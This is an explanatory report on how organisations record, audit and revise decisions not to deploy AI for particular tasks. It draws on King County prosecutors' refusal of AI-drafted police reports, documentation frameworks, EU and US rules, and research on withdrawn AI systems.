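# Documenting and auditing decisions not to deploy AI for particular tasks

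## What a decision not to deploy AI is

A decision not to deploy AI is a deliberate choice, by someone with the authority to make it, not to release an AI system or capability, or not to use it for a stated task. Technology companies, public agencies, employers and legislatures all make such decisions. Some last for years and others only months, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a decision still stands, because a refusal produces so little paperwork.

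On 25 September 2024, Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle, told the area's police chiefs and sheriff in a memo that his office would not accept any police report narrative produced with the help of AI. A few police agencies had asked about ChatGPT and Draft One, which is made by the police-equipment company Axon and drafts reports from body-camera audio. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, obtained the memo through a public records request and published it in full.

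It is a good record of a refusal because it shows who decided, what the office refuses and why. Clark wrote that most AI products do not comply with the rules that keep criminal justice information confidential. Draft One does comply, but it makes errors small enough for a reviewing officer to miss. One otherwise excellent report wrongly placed an officer at the scene. Draft One keeps no copy of what it wrote, so an officer who swears to such a report and later blames the software cannot prove that the software made the error. Axon answered that it had calibrated the model to limit speculation and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, but it did not mention the missing drafts.

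In September 2027, the memo would be enough to show that the office had made this decision, but it would be much harder to show that the office had kept to it. The office would need some ground for believing that it had accepted no AI-assisted narratives, and a finished narrative looks much the same whether an officer or software drafted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in 2025 that a Draft One draft disappears once the officer closes the window, and that no log separates the software's sentences from the officer's. An officer who pastes notes into ChatGPT leaves no record in Axon's systems. *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief from Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of elected prosecutors, describes King County as the first prosecutors' office in the country to announce such a refusal. It also acknowledges that nobody can currently know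 how many police departments use these tools.

The scope of the refusal became uncertain within about six months, when another public body described it as narrower than its text. Seattle's Office of Police Accountability, the city's police watchdog, had received a complaint in August 2024 that a sergeant was using ChatGPT, Grammarly and other AI tools to help write internal reports. According to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025), the sergeant acknowledged using AI but denied entering sensitive information. In an April 2025 letter, quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, the watchdog said the prosecutors' position did not apply because this was not a criminal case. That reading is defensible, because prosecutors can only turn away what the police send them. But the watchdog also described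 the position as a statement about Axon Draft One, whereas Clark had written about AI in general and had mentioned ChatGPT by name.

### Deciding against a use, and merely not using

An organisation has never considered most of the AI that it does not use. In Seattle, for example, the watchdog found that the police department's policy on computers and software gave no guidance on whether or how employees may use AI, although a captain said that officers had been cautioned about unsecured tools such as Grammarly. The department had not decided against using AI for internal reports, so an officer who wrote all of them without it in 2024 was not complying with a refusal. This kind of non-use involves no decision to record or audit, and it can end at any time without anyone reversing one.

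It also matters whether whoever makes the decision has authority over the system. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and defined abandonment as a decision by "actors with jurisdiction over the system" to stop developing, deploying or using it. They distinguished this from refusal by individuals, such as the drivers who put stickers over the AI cameras that Amazon had introduced to watch them. The stickers stopped those cameras from recording, but Amazon had not decided to stop using them.

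Johnson and colleagues confined their definition to systems dropped because of actual or potential harm. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, removed that condition and counted decisions made for any reason, including cost, poor data and a change of priorities. They also separated non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment (or, more plainly, withdrawal), a decision to stop building or using one. The earlier definition had combined the two. The wider definition seems better for judging whether a refusal will last. An organisation that dropped a system because it was too expensive may want it back when the price falls, but a lower price presumably wouldn't change the decision if the system was dropped as discriminatory.

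A warning is weaker than a refusal, though the two are easy to confuse in retrospect. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI to help write reports while the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives. A request for disclosure assumes that some officers will use the tool, whereas King County's prosecutors told officers not to use it.

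### The main forms

A developer, the organisation that builds a model or product, can withhold it. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November. A developer can also sell a product but forbid a particular use in its terms. In 2024, Microsoft did this when it barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

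A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. It can rule out AI for particular tasks while using it freely for others, and a task it rules out is a declined use. For example, the technology news site Techdirt uses AI to criticise and stress-test drafts, but not to write its articles.

An organization can also withdraw a system after deploying it. The National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa. Arkansas stopped using an algorithm that had cut home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, but only after a state court ruling and three years of resistance from state officials. Lastly, a government can ban a use of AI, either by its own agencies or by others. In 2019, San Francisco barred its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition.

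These forms of refusal differ in whose compliance they depend on. A developer that withholds a model controls the only copies, and outsiders can see whether the model is on sale, but not whether the company uses it internally. A term of use binds customers, whom the developer may or may not monitor. A declined use depends on what employees do each day, often while working alone. The King County prosecutors' refusal is harder still to uphold, because police reports are written by officers who work for other agencies and whose chiefs may be buying the software.

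### Why launches leave records and refusals mostly do not

When an organisation starts using an AI system, people create records without setting out to document anything. Someone signs a contract and pays invoices, administrators open accounts, the software logs activity, and users complain when it goes wrong, sometimes to a journalist. King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) starts from the premise that staff who use generative AI create records by using it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* has sections on audit trails and usage reports. When a department considers a product in a meeting and decides against it, none of these records are created, and the only trace may be a line in somebody's notes.

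Chappidi and Singh wrote that projects organisations decline or drop receive fewer resources and often less formal documentation, and that practitioners find them less memorable. In their own research, fewer than 5% of the entries in the incident database they searched involved an abandoned system, and the practitioners they surveyed more readily described projects that went ahead.

Some uses of AI also leave almost no record, as Draft One's vanishing drafts show, and the rules do not always require one. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that under recent guidance from the US National Archives, federal employees who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow records retention rules. This weakens any check that relies on finding traces of forbidden use.

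Refusals can be documented very well when an organisation requires it. Under the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office's *Filing and Disposition Standards* (2026), for example, a deputy who declines to charge a suspect must write the specific reasons on a form and give a copy to the detective who brought the case. The detective can appeal to the head of the unit or the chief deputy, and a police chief can ask for the elected Prosecutor's personal review. A deputy who wants to depart from the standards needs a senior colleague's approval and must file a written exception with reasons. Defence lawyers cite old exceptions when they ask for new ones, so the office has a reason to look them up and compare them. Norm Maleng, a former Prosecutor, wrote in 1987 that police seldom used the appeal, partly because they could read the deputy's written reasons.

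The AI memo had none of these procedures. Clark invited questions, but he set out no process for exceptions or appeals. One explanation is that a decision not to charge starts with a file that someone in the deputy's office has to act on, whereas no file arrives when an officer writes a report without AI or quietly uses ChatGPT. An organisation that wants a record of decisions not to use AI therefore has to add a step at which someone records them.

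Anyone responsible for such a decision therefore has to work out what to write down when making it, how somebody else could check that people are keeping to it, and how to keep it in force after the people who made it have moved on. The answers depend on each other. Nobody can check compliance with a decision whose scope is unclear, as the Seattle sergeant's case suggests, and without checks, people will probably keep to a decision only as long as it is convenient.

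### Revision and erosion

Some decisions not to deploy AI should be temporary. Clark expected AI to help prosecutors one day, and he wrote that the office had made its decision "for now". Some of his reasons were about products on sale in 2024, and they may stop applying as products change.

The missing draft is the clearest case. Under the California Legislature's *SB 524*, police must disclose on an official report that they used AI to write it, and the agency must keep the first draft. EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not meet this requirement, so either Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the evidence themselves. Axon's user guide now has an entry for an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that the company has changed the product, at least for agencies that want the feature. If so, one of King County's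 objections is now much weaker, even though California's law does not bind police in Washington State. The objection about small errors still applies, because a saved draft would help an officer show that the software invented a colleague at the scene but would not prevent the error.

Suppose that by 2027 the prosecutors accept AI-assisted narratives. This could be a revision, which is a change to an earlier refusal by a recorded decision with stated reasons. For example, Clark or a successor might have reviewed the objections, found that the software now keeps drafts and makes fewer errors, and sent the police chiefs a new memo with conditions attached. Or it could be erosion, the weakening of a refusal without any such decision, through exceptions, workarounds, renaming or neglect. Deputies on deadline might have stopped asking how officers had written their reports, one department might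 have got an informal exception that its neighbours heard about, and a new version of the product might have arrived under a name that nobody connected with the memo. The case files might look identical either way, but a defence lawyer who asks who weighed the risk of false statements can get an answer only after a revision, because in erosion nobody weighed it.

A withdrawn system can also reappear under another name or owner, or in another place or product. Chappidi and Singh give the example of Uber, which suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued operating in Pittsburgh. Reappearance may be a revision if someone with authority reopened the question, or a form of erosion if no one did.

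The distinction also guards against the opposite mistake of treating every lasting refusal as a success. Clark acknowledged that report writing is slow and that some departments are extremely short of staff. If the software became reliable but the ban stayed because nobody remembered to review it, officers would keep losing hours for no benefit. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations set out, and keep up to date, the conditions under which they would revisit an abandoned system. They can do this with a review trigger, an event or date fixed in advance that reopens the decision. Clark's memo has no review trigger, so its "for now" could mean six months or ten years.

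### Experience from medicine

Studies of AI refusals are few and recent. Health systems have tried for much longer to get people to stop doing things, and researchers have measured the results. Low-value care is care that does patients little or no good, or more harm than good. *Using theories and frameworks to understand how to reduce low-value healthcare* gives the examples of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for older people who cannot sleep, and scans for low back pain. *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* reports estimates that 12 to 15% of patients receive at least one inappropriate practice in a year. De-implementation is organised work to reduce or end such practices once they are established. It can mean removing a practice, replacing it with a better one, using it less often, or restricting it to certain patients or settings.

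Researchers have tested de-implementation in randomised trials, which compare clinics or clinicians assigned by chance to different approaches. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* reports that a search published in 2022 found 227 such trials. No body of research that large exists for AI. The obstacles doctors face sound similar to those in AI: *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research* lists fear of malpractice claims, pressure from patients, and uncertainty about what not to do.

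Decisions not to deploy AI differ from de-implementation in medicine in two ways. De-implementation deals with habits that clinicians already have, while many decisions not to use AI are made before any habit has formed, which should make them easier to keep. But it is harder to measure whether people keep them. A needless scan usually leaves an order, an image and a bill, so researchers can count scans before and after a campaign. When ChatGPT helps to write a police report, the report itself may be the only record.

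## What existing forms and rules ask organisations to record

Organisations fill in many forms about AI, some voluntarily and some because a law or policy requires it. None of the main forms requires an organisation to record that it considered AI for a task and decided against it, though several cover part of such a record. A fair test of each form is whether someone could use it three years later to find out that an organisation declined a use, who decided, and why.

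### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a machine-learning model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and included a field for out-of-scope uses, meaning tasks for which people should not use the model. A datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset, and the template by Timnit Gebru and colleagues includes a similar question about tasks for which nobody should use the data. A developer that completed either one properly would publish a warning under its own name, perhaps with a reason.

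A model card's warning about unsuitable uses shows what the developer thinks users should avoid, but not what any user decided. If a hospital reads that a model is unsuitable for diagnosis and so doesn't use it for that, the decision isn't recorded on the card. Nor is it recorded there if a hospital ignores the warning.

Developers also tend to leave the out-of-scope uses field empty. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies of how people use them in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. They reported that many public model cards lack details about out-of-scope uses, and that fewer than 30% contain evaluation results, even though developers have presumably already produced them.

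System cards are documents in which AI companies describe a product, the tests they ran on it and the safeguards they added. They often explain which requests the product will refuse. Companies normally publish them at launch, so a withheld model usually has no card. Companies also choose whether to mention features they cut during development.

All of these documents describe something that exists. Winecoff and Bogen sorted the 37 frameworks by whether they dealt with data, models, whole systems, or methods and tasks, and a project that ended before anyone built a model fits awkwardly under any of those headings. Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark made a similar complaint about AI ethics more broadly in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019). They argued that the public statements of principle they studied treated building AI better as the only ethical way forward and left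 little room for not building it. The complaint seems right about model cards and datasheets, which start from a finished model or dataset, but it is less fair to some of the standards for managing AI risk.

### Standards and safety frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under the framework, an organisation first maps the setting in which a system would operate. By the end of that stage, NIST expects it to know enough for an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The organisation later decides again whether to proceed and considers workable alternatives that do not involve AI. Other provisions cover deactivating a system whose results do not fit its intended use, and retiring systems safely.

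NIST's framework has no provision for recording decisions not to deploy AI and keeping those records where others can find them. It does include an inventory of AI systems, but a proposal that stopped at the first stage never became a system to list. NIST could easily have added such a provision, since the framework already includes one for documenting risks that organisations will not or cannot measure. Organisations could document their no-go decisions in the same way, and some may already do so, but none are required to report it.

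ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is stricter about records, and outside auditors can certify organisations against it. The standard lists controls, which are safeguards such as impact assessments and data checks. An organisation must justify each control it includes or leaves out in a "statement of applicability". This is nearly the right kind of record, because someone responsible writes down a reason for each exclusion and an auditor later reads it, but it covers excluded safeguards rather than tasks. The standard does not require a list of the tasks from which an organisation has excluded AI, so a company can be certified without one. It could add such a list to the same document for its auditor to check.

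Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies, and to not developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below predefined thresholds. This is a conditional decision not to deploy, made in advance, and its scope is clearer than that of most refusals. Outsiders might still never learn that a company had acted on it. The companies promised to be open about how they applied their policies except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and a company that had withheld a dangerous model could probably claim both exceptions. Companies also revise their policies, so a reader needs the old versions as well as the current one.

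### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, software that infers people's emotions at work or school. These bans have applied since February 2025. In effect, legislators have decided against these uses for everyone, and the text is public. But an employer that stops using emotion-recognition software because of Article 5 does not have to record that it stopped or keep evidence of it.

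The newest bans give developers more reason to keep evidence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, extended Article 5 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, dates the new prohibitions from 2 December 2026. They cover systems intended to generate such material, and also general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider (the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market) lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists filters, refusal training and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, and counts preventive measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably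 prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider could hardly demonstrate that without keeping its test results. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so it has much less reason to keep evidence.

Within the EU AI Act, Article 6(4) comes closest to requiring a written record of a decision not to deploy AI. The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, a category that covers many uses in hiring, education, policing and welfare. If a provider concludes that a system in one of these fields is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, the provider must document that assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. The provider must also show the document to a national authority on request and register the system in an EU database.

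The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop that registration. The final regulation kept it but reduced the information providers have to enter. Its preamble describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and confirms the duty to document the assessment. The regulation also postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 6 is among the postponed rules, so the duty to write the assessment probably starts in December 2027 too. There is some doubt because the postponement refers to systems "classified as high-risk", and a provider writes this assessment when it thinks its system is not high-risk. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission's guidelines on classification were also still in draft when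 the regulation came out in July.

An Article 6(4) assessment would pass most of the test, because it comes from an identifiable company, gives reasons, predates the launch, and must be shown to an authority on request. However, it explains why a provider is going ahead under lighter rules. Article 6(4) doesn't require a record from a provider that examined the same system, found it high-risk and abandoned it.

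The database may still record some withdrawals. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the entry for a high-risk system includes its status, which can show that the system is no longer on the market or that the provider has recalled it. The entry has no field for explaining why.

### Public registers in the United States and Britain

American federal agencies offer the best evidence of what recording rules produce in practice, because they have to publish their records. Every year, each agency outside defence and intelligence compiles an inventory of its AI uses under instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) divides these uses into four stages, which are pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. A retired use is one that the agency reported the year before and has since stopped developing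 or using. The agency must list it as retired in one inventory and can omit it from later ones, but may never give its ID to another use.

A search three years later would therefore work only if somebody had kept the old files. An agency does not have to list an idea it rejected between two inventories, or a pilot that began and ended between them. The form has fields for the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits, the outputs, the vendor and the starting date, but none for when the agency stopped, who made that decision or why.

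Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory and had retired 314 of them, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file. That is about 9%, the same share as in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop. The counts for the four stages add up to only 3,273, so 338 entries apparently have no stage, and some of those may also be retirements. The inventory shows that agencies stop using AI fairly often, but not how many of the 314 uses ended because they were unsafe, cost too much, or had a contract that ran out.

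Researchers cannot always tell a retired use from a renamed one, because some agencies do not keep the required IDs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) had to match entries by agency and name, and matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

Agencies record even less about everyday uses. OMB lets an agency certify collectively that it uses AI for any of 20 common purposes, including first drafts, summaries of long reports and computer code. If one bureau banned AI drafting while the rest of its department kept using it, the inventory would not change.

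OMB also requires an agency that uses no AI to report this to OMB and post a notice on its website. Few rules require an organisation to disclose that it does not do something. But the notice only has to state that the agency does not currently use AI, so an agency can post one without ever having decided against using AI.

The rules for riskier uses are more demanding. In memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, OMB defined a high-impact use as one whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, such as testing, monitoring and a way to appeal, or stop using the AI. One safeguard is a written impact assessment that covers the effects "of using or not using AI". The agency therefore has to consider not using AI, but it does so in a document it completes while preparing to deploy it.

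An agency that wants to keep using a system without one of the safeguards needs a waiver. Its chief AI officer must write a determination based on a risk assessment of that system, report the justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that the waiver is still valid, and publish a summary. An agency that stops using the system only has to change the system's stage to "retired". OMB therefore learns much more about why an agency bypassed a safeguard than about why it gave up a system.

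FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the year ended on 3 April 2026. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any non-compliant use, but did not name one in the quoted statement. NASA said it had removed its non-compliant uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" to "retired" or "pre-deployment", which exempted them from the safeguards. The department may well intend to revive any use it moved back to pre-deployment.

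A State Department spokesperson said that the department had not decommissioned any of its AI uses, yet its new inventory listed a high-impact use, which had been in a pilot earlier in the year, as retired. The spokesperson may have been mistaken, or may not have counted ending a pilot as decommissioning. The reason for the retirement would probably have shown which, but the form has no place to record it.

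Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some uses, including a records management system at the Environmental Protection Agency and two Microsoft Copilot tools at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Across the government, agencies judged 110 uses not to be high-impact even though they belong to categories that OMB presumes are. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses since 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and that in more than half of the cases they argued that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

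That argument may often be correct, but outsiders can't easily test it because officials nearly always do something with an AI's output before they act on it. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in its inventory. Its inspector general has since called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The limits of the stricter category are also still changing. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it. Agencies must record a downgrade from a presumed category in writing and publish a summary, so relabelling a system should leave a fuller record than abandoning it.

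Agencies often fill in existing forms incompletely. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics gives a figure of roughly 70% for each safeguard, but that includes uses not yet deployed, for which agencies did not have to provide the information. After reviewing earlier inventories, the GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that fifteen agencies add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. AI Analytics publishes a blank as "not stated", never as "no". Anyone who uses an inventory to check a decision not to deploy AI needs the same caution, because a missing entry may mean only that nobody reported the use.

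Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy requires central departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The template covers which phase the tool is in, including retirement, and the alternatives the department considered before choosing the tool. A department that decides against using an algorithm has no tool to describe, so it publishes no record.

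### The case against more paperwork

There are good reasons to be wary of the obvious remedy, which is another form. Winecoff and Bogen found little empirical evidence that directly links documentation to better governance. For 26 of the 37 frameworks in their list of publications, including model cards and datasheets, the evaluation consisted of applying the framework to an example, and four had no evaluation at all.

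They also describe people who have to document their work but get no credit for it. These people copy text from older documents, even ones about different systems, and leave questions blank. Those who write the documents often don't benefit from them. These problems should be worse for a declined use, because the team has moved on to another project and nobody is waiting for the document.

A manager who asks a team whether it should use AI for a task might do about as much good as a documentation template. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, practitioners who had documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often raised similar concerns once a researcher asked, and both groups struggled to produce a concrete plan.

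Legal risk may also discourage organisations from keeping records. Winecoff and Bogen thought it plausible that practitioners avoid writing down possible harms in case the documents reach outsiders. This concern is greater for decisions not to deploy, because a company that records that it dropped one hiring tool because it discriminated has created useful evidence for anyone who sues over a similar tool that it kept.

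A form can also discourage the decision it is meant to record. If only formal refusals require paperwork, managers will let proposals lapse without deciding anything. Paperwork may similarly have discouraged agencies from using the federal waivers, which require more of it than anything else in M-25-21. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use, and the one it described, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was for a tool that the Department of Energy did not even class as high-impact. It is equally possible that few agencies needed a waiver.

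These objections are stronger against a long new template than against a few lines written at the time of the decision. Winecoff and Bogen note that practitioners often forget details they did not record during development, and that reconstructing them later is slow and error-prone. The reasons for a decision are especially hard to recover, because software can generate much of a technical description automatically but not the rationale. An engineer who finds an abandoned model could probably work out how it performed, but not that a lawyer objected to it. Practitioners in the studies Winecoff and Bogen reviewed also saw value in documenting failed approaches so that colleagues would not repeat them.

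Some of the gaps would be easy to close in forms that organisations already complete. OMB could add fields for a reason and a date to the entry for a retired use, and keep the entry for longer than a year. A company with an ISO certificate could list its declined uses next to its excluded controls. Either change would help only if somebody reads the result. When King County prosecutors decline a charge, the detective who brought the case has an interest in reading their written reasons. Nobody has a comparable interest in most retired AI systems, so a new field would probably end up as blank as the existing ones.

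| Instrument | Position in late 2026 | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards and datasheets | Voluntary | The developer's warnings against particular uses | Whether anyone declined the use; developers often leave out the warnings |
| System cards | Mostly voluntary; companies publish them at launch | Tests, safeguards and requests that the product refuses | Models held back and features cut |
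| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A go/no-go decision; procedures for deactivation | Any set record of a "no" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Reasons for excluding a safeguard | Reasons for excluding a use of AI |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Company policies | Conditions for not developing or deploying a model | Often, whether a company has acted on them |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force; new bans since 2 December 2026 | The banned uses | Who stopped a banned use, and evidence that they did |
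| EU AI Act, Article 6(4) | Probably applies from December 2027 | Why a provider considers a system not high-risk | Systems that a provider gave up |
| US federal inventory | In force, yearly | Retired uses, for one year | Who stopped the use, when and why; ideas rejected early |
| US waivers and "not high-impact" determinations | In force | Written reasons for skipping a safeguard or changing a label | Reasons for stopping |
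| UK algorithmic transparency records | Government policy for central departments | Tools, their phase and the alternatives considered | Tools that a department decided not to adopt |

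## Studies of AI systems that were declined or withdrawn

No register lists decisions not to deploy AI, so researchers have searched reports of systems that caused trouble, asked practitioners about projects they dropped, interviewed officials, and traced withdrawn datasets through later papers. Each method finds some refusals much more easily than others, so the results depend heavily on where the researchers looked.

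### Why organisations drop AI systems

Chappidi and Singh used two sources and got nearly opposite results. The first was the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing each organisation's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They discarded 52, some because the incident did not involve an AI system and others because the organisation had only updated its system or had brought it back. The remaining 91 withdrawals date from 2016 to 2025.

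Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases. Bias or discrimination came up in 41 cases, and privacy or security also came up in 41. A shortage of money, expertise or time contributed to only four. In 77 cases (85%), the organisation had already deployed the system.

The paper's text and its summary table give different counts for the other reasons. The differences are small for pressure from the public and other stakeholders (48 or 45 cases) and for legal concerns (38 or 37). But organisational reasons, such as a change of priorities, contributed to either three cases or ten, so it is hard to say how often they mattered. Ethics is the most common reason on either count.

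For their other source, Chappidi and Singh recruited practitioners through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 who qualified described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should not have. Ethical concerns were a factor in three of the 12 and in none of the five. Across all 17 projects, respondents cited technical difficulties, such as missing data or poor performance, in 14 and a shortage of resources in nine. Respondents said that only one of the 12 abandoned projects had been dropped at the deployment stage.

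Much of this gap comes from how cases enter each sample. A system usually enters an incident database because someone outside the organisation publicly objected to it, so it was probably already running and the objection was probably about harm. Journalists would not have reported a case like the one a survey respondent described, in which the team dropped a tool for spotting fraudulent cryptocurrency users because labelling the data was too hard.

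The survey includes such projects, but it has its own bias. Respondents volunteered and chose which projects to describe, and some may not have wanted to tell researchers that their employer had nearly built something discriminatory. Twelve cases are also far too few to estimate a proportion. The figure of 81 out of 91 therefore applies only to withdrawals that became public, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for all refusals.

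The reasons an organisation gives in public may not be its only ones. Stanford took its language model Alpaca offline after critics raised concerns about misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few organisations publicly explained why they had abandoned an algorithm. Those that did often cited harm as a main reason, but the researchers suspected that some had other motives, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections. Undisclosed motives make it harder to predict whether a withdrawal will last.

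In three of the abandoned projects in the survey, including an attempt to build a language model in-house, respondents said it was cheaper or easier to outsource the work or buy an existing tool. These were not decisions against using AI, since a company that stops building a chatbot and buys one instead still uses AI for the task.

### How public campaigns end a system

Johnson and colleagues studied only public disputes. Of the 40 campaigns they examined, 24 ended in withdrawal, and the other 16 systems were still in use when they wrote. They built a timeline for each campaign from news articles, court documents, social media posts and public records, and sorted the events into six phases:

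1. Discovery: critics learn that a system exists, or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: they gather evidence about it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they have found.
4. Dialogue: the organisation responds, or refuses to.
5. Decision: someone with authority repairs the system, drops it or leaves it alone.
6. Death: the organisation moves away from the system, and the people it affected may seek redress.

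A campaign can repeat phases or skip them. In February 2017, Pittsburgh began a pilot of software for predicting crime hotspots, working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The public learned of it in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper. Students filed records requests and, in June 2020, started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city then said the pilot had ended, and three months later the council permanently banned predictive policing. Without the campaign, the city might have let the pilot end without telling anyone, and no ban would have prevented it from starting another.

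Other organisations acted much faster. The National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice. Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to stop using an algorithm that screened child welfare calls two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products and stand-alone chatbots were withdrawn more quickly than systems that an agency's other procedures depended on. When courts struck down algorithms that set home care hours, for example, officials had to find another way to assess people at short notice.

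The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Johnson and colleagues chose campaigns that covered a range of fields and had left enough public material for a timeline, which favours disputes that attracted attention. A company that withdrew a system before anyone complained would have had little chance of being included. They also counted a product as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it.

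They also found that withdrawals ordered by courts or regulators under existing law often took several years, whereas new rules that explicitly banned a type of system took far less time and money. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over cuts to home care.

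The comparison is plausible but probably favours bans. A lawsuit has a clear starting date, but a council's vote may follow years of campaigning, and proposals that never pass are easy to leave out. The Idaho settlement also guaranteed people their original care budgets, which a ban alone would not have done. This was unusual, because most organisations that withdrew a system after deploying it did not revisit the decisions they had made with it. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not re-examine rejected CVs, and agencies did not reopen closed child welfare investigations.

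### Refusals that stay inside organisations

Most practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to build an AI system. One, whose project ended while the team was still defining the problem, said the organisation needed "a centralized AI strategy". Objections that don't stop a project may also go largely unrecorded. Another respondent warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might produce false ones, but the client wanted AI and the project continued.

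Interviews can uncover refusals that no database contains. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at three US public agencies about how they decide whether to build or buy AI. One manager's team had finished a tool that scored the risk in possible cases of child maltreatment, to help staff decide which to investigate. The agency never deployed it because a director objected. She had been a teenage parent from a minority background, her own family had dealt with child services, and she doubted that the tool would have helped them. The manager thought it would have rated her family as very low risk.

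In this case, someone with the authority to decide clearly chose not to deploy a finished AI system for a specific task. But the tool never harmed anyone, so there was no incident to report. The only published account comes from a manager who disagreed with the decision, and it identifies neither the agency nor the director. The decision may also have been easy to overturn. Interviewees said the agency's leaders had held very different views of AI over the years, so a new director could have approved the tool without ever hearing the objection.

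Several leaders and developers also told Kawakami and colleagues that attorneys had advised them not to build a new decision-making tool, because an opponent might use its output against the agency in court. Another leader complained that the attorneys considered a tool's risks but not its benefits to families, and avoided them altogether. Legal refusals at that agency therefore depended partly on whether staff consulted the attorneys.

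Agencies also acquired AI without anyone deciding to adopt it. Officials at one city agency said vendors often added AI features to software the city already used, through routine updates and without telling the city. One of these officials had started a project to document where the city's departments were using AI. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes a city that received software from the data company Palantir as a gift. Because the city paid nothing, the gift did not trigger the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council, and important officials did not know about it. If a department had ruled out AI for a task, such an update or gift could introduce it anyway, without anyone reconsidering the decision.

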